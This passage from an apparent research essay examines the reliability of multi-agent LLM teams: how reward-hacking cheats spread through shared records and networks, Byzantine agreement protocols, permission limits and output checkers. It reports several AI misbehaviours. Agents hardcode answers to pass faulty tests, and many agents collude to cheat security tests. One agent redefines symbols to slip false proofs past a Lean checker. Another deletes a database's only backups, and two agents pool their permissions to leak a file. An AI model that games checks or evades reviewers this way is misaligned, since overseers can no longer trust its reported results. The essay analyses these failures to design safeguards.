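Agents can also pass faults to each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the incorrect test. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that recognized the test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

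Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which automatic tests had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted the records to control what agents saw. Showing the main model one accepted cheat instead of none raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

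In a further experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid had not fixed the behaviour of 191 agents in each network. The share of these who cheated rose from 11% (about 21 agents) in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% (about 57) three rounds later. Some of the first 21 started on their own, since the planted cheater had only six neighbours.

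This undermines a certificate that limits the number of faulty members to $k$. Suppose five agents vote, and an attacker controls one of them and makes it cheat. If the other four see only honest work and each cheats independently with probability 4%, the cheaters reach a majority in 0.9% of cases. This rises to 99.9% if all four see an accepted cheat and each cheats independently with probability 94%.

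The definition of $W_k(\pi)$ still holds, because the healthy members' policies include their reactions to what they read. An exact calculation with $k = 1$ would include cheating that healthy members copy from the faulty one. The error comes from simplifying the calculation by assuming that everyone outside the faulty group follows the plan. To keep that assumption, $k$ must count every member that a faulty one could influence, directly or through others, as well as those that may go wrong unprompted. In a team with one shared record, that means counting the whole team. The theory of fixed and moving faults doesn't help, because it also limits how many members are faulty at once.

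The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

Newer models also cheat less often. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of trials on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. But if each of 256 agents independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the probability that at least one cheats is about 87%.

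Cheating has also spread outside controlled experiments. An independent investigation described in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests. It is uncertain how much they influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

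### Proved agreement and correct answers

Research on Byzantine fault tolerance has produced methods for computers to agree even when some of them are faulty. The classical result is that $N$ members who can all communicate directly can reach exact agreement when $B$ of them are Byzantine if and only if $N \ge 3B+1$. This shows that a suitable procedure exists, but it doesn't guarantee that language models will agree if they are simply asked to.

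In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4 to 16 agents had to settle on one number and had no reason to prefer any number over another. Even with no faulty member, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Most failed runs ran out of time rather than settling on a corrupted value. The agents used small open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger model did much better.

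Adding a classical procedure can fix this. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, discarded the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest proposals before showing the rest to each agent. In ten trials with 15 honest and two Byzantine agents, the honest agents agreed once without the filter and every time with it. The attackers pushed towards extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove, so a subtler attacker might do better.

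Agreement on an arbitrary number is enough when a team only needs to choose the same exit, but not when one answer is right. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, separate agreement from correctness and show how their own protocol failed. Ten agents judged whether evidence supported a claim, and up to $f = 2$ could be Byzantine. A verdict needed $2f+1 = 5$ signatures, which ensures that at least three come from honest agents.

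Five of the eight honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". Both Byzantine agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at five to five, and the protocol broke ties in favour of "support". It therefore produced a valid certificate for the wrong verdict, and every honest agent could verify the signatures and agree on what the group had decided.

A stricter rule prevents this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by more than $f$ votes. The verdict then also leads among the honest agents, because removing $f$ Byzantine votes cannot erase the lead. But a valid certificate doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct, because the honest agents may share a misconception.

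The same gap appears in a method that lets agents judge each other's answers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring ones and revises its own answer. The method's central property is that the remaining answers score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But each agent assigns the scores itself, so a persuasive wrong answer can be kept.

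In tests with seven agents, one adversarial and two weak, the final answer was right on 79% to 80% of mathematics problems, depending on the network. An earlier method that trusted each agent's stated confidence got 35% to 43% right. These results are good evidence that the filter works against the attack tested, but the proof does not establish these accuracy rates.

### Limiting permissions

Some bounds hold regardless of what the models do. If software outside the model lets each of ten agents spend at most $100 a day, the team cannot spend more than $1,000 a day, even if an attacker controls all ten. The partner set then consists of every sequence of permitted actions, so the certificate still holds when agents are upgraded, swapped or given malicious inputs. It also holds for any number of faulty members, whether or not they fail independently.

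Like a shield against collisions, such a bound limits losses but doesn't guarantee useful work. It also has to cover the agents' combined permissions. Suppose one agent may read confidential files but not send email, and another may send email but not read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but the first can pass a file to the second, which can then email it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a case of this kind involving CaMeL, a system that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. CaMeL's guarantee no longer holds when one agent calls another as a tool.

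Permissions also don't ensure that a permitted action is wise. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to free up disk space and deletes a database's only current backups. A Byzantine agreement protocol would still execute that command correctly on every machine.

### Checking outputs

He and Yu therefore put a gate between the agents and the system. Several reviewers with different models and roles examine each proposed action, and the gate executes it only after enough of them approve. In their own test scenarios, this cut the rate of unsafe approvals from 18.5% with one reviewer to 0.3%.

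A checker can support a minimum return if the team has a trusted fallback, such as a simple program, for when the checker rejects an output. Let $v$ be the fallback's guaranteed return, $c$ the cost of accepting a bad output and $\beta$ the highest probability that the checker accepts any given bad output. If good outputs earn at least $v$, then for every possible team

$$\text{expected return} \ge (1-\beta)v - \beta c$$

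With $v = 0.3$ and $c = 10$, the guarantee is 0.3 for a perfect checker, 0.27 at $\beta = 0.3\%$, and slightly below zero at $\beta = 3\%$.

However, $\beta$ must hold for the worst output, whereas He and Yu's 0.3% is an average over scenarios. Even if the rate were 0.3% for every output, an agent with 100 independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one bad output through. If the checker has a consistent flaw, an agent that finds it succeeds every time, so $\beta = 1$.

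*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents proving mathematical statements. The checker combined the proof language Lean, a list of forbidden words and a comparison of the code. One agent found that it could make a hard problem trivial by redefining mathematical symbols. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. Some agents audited the false proofs and raised alarms, but the checker had already accepted them.

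More reviewers do not remove this weakness if their votes pass through one unreliable component. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives the probability that the whole system fails as

$$\theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi_k$$

where $\theta_V$ is the probability that the component combining the votes fails and $\Phi_k$ is the probability that too many agents do. With five independent reviewers and a combining component that fails 2% of the time, the total is 2.8%. With any number of reviewers it is at least 2%.

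A good checker may also fail to protect the rest of the team. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though nearly all the records labelled it as rejected. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

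Permissions still matter when the checker fails completely ($\beta = 1$), because the bound is then $-c$ and permissions can limit $c$. If the permitted actions can do at most 0.5 of damage instead of 10, the worst expected return rises from −10 to −0.5, whatever the agents have learned about the checker.
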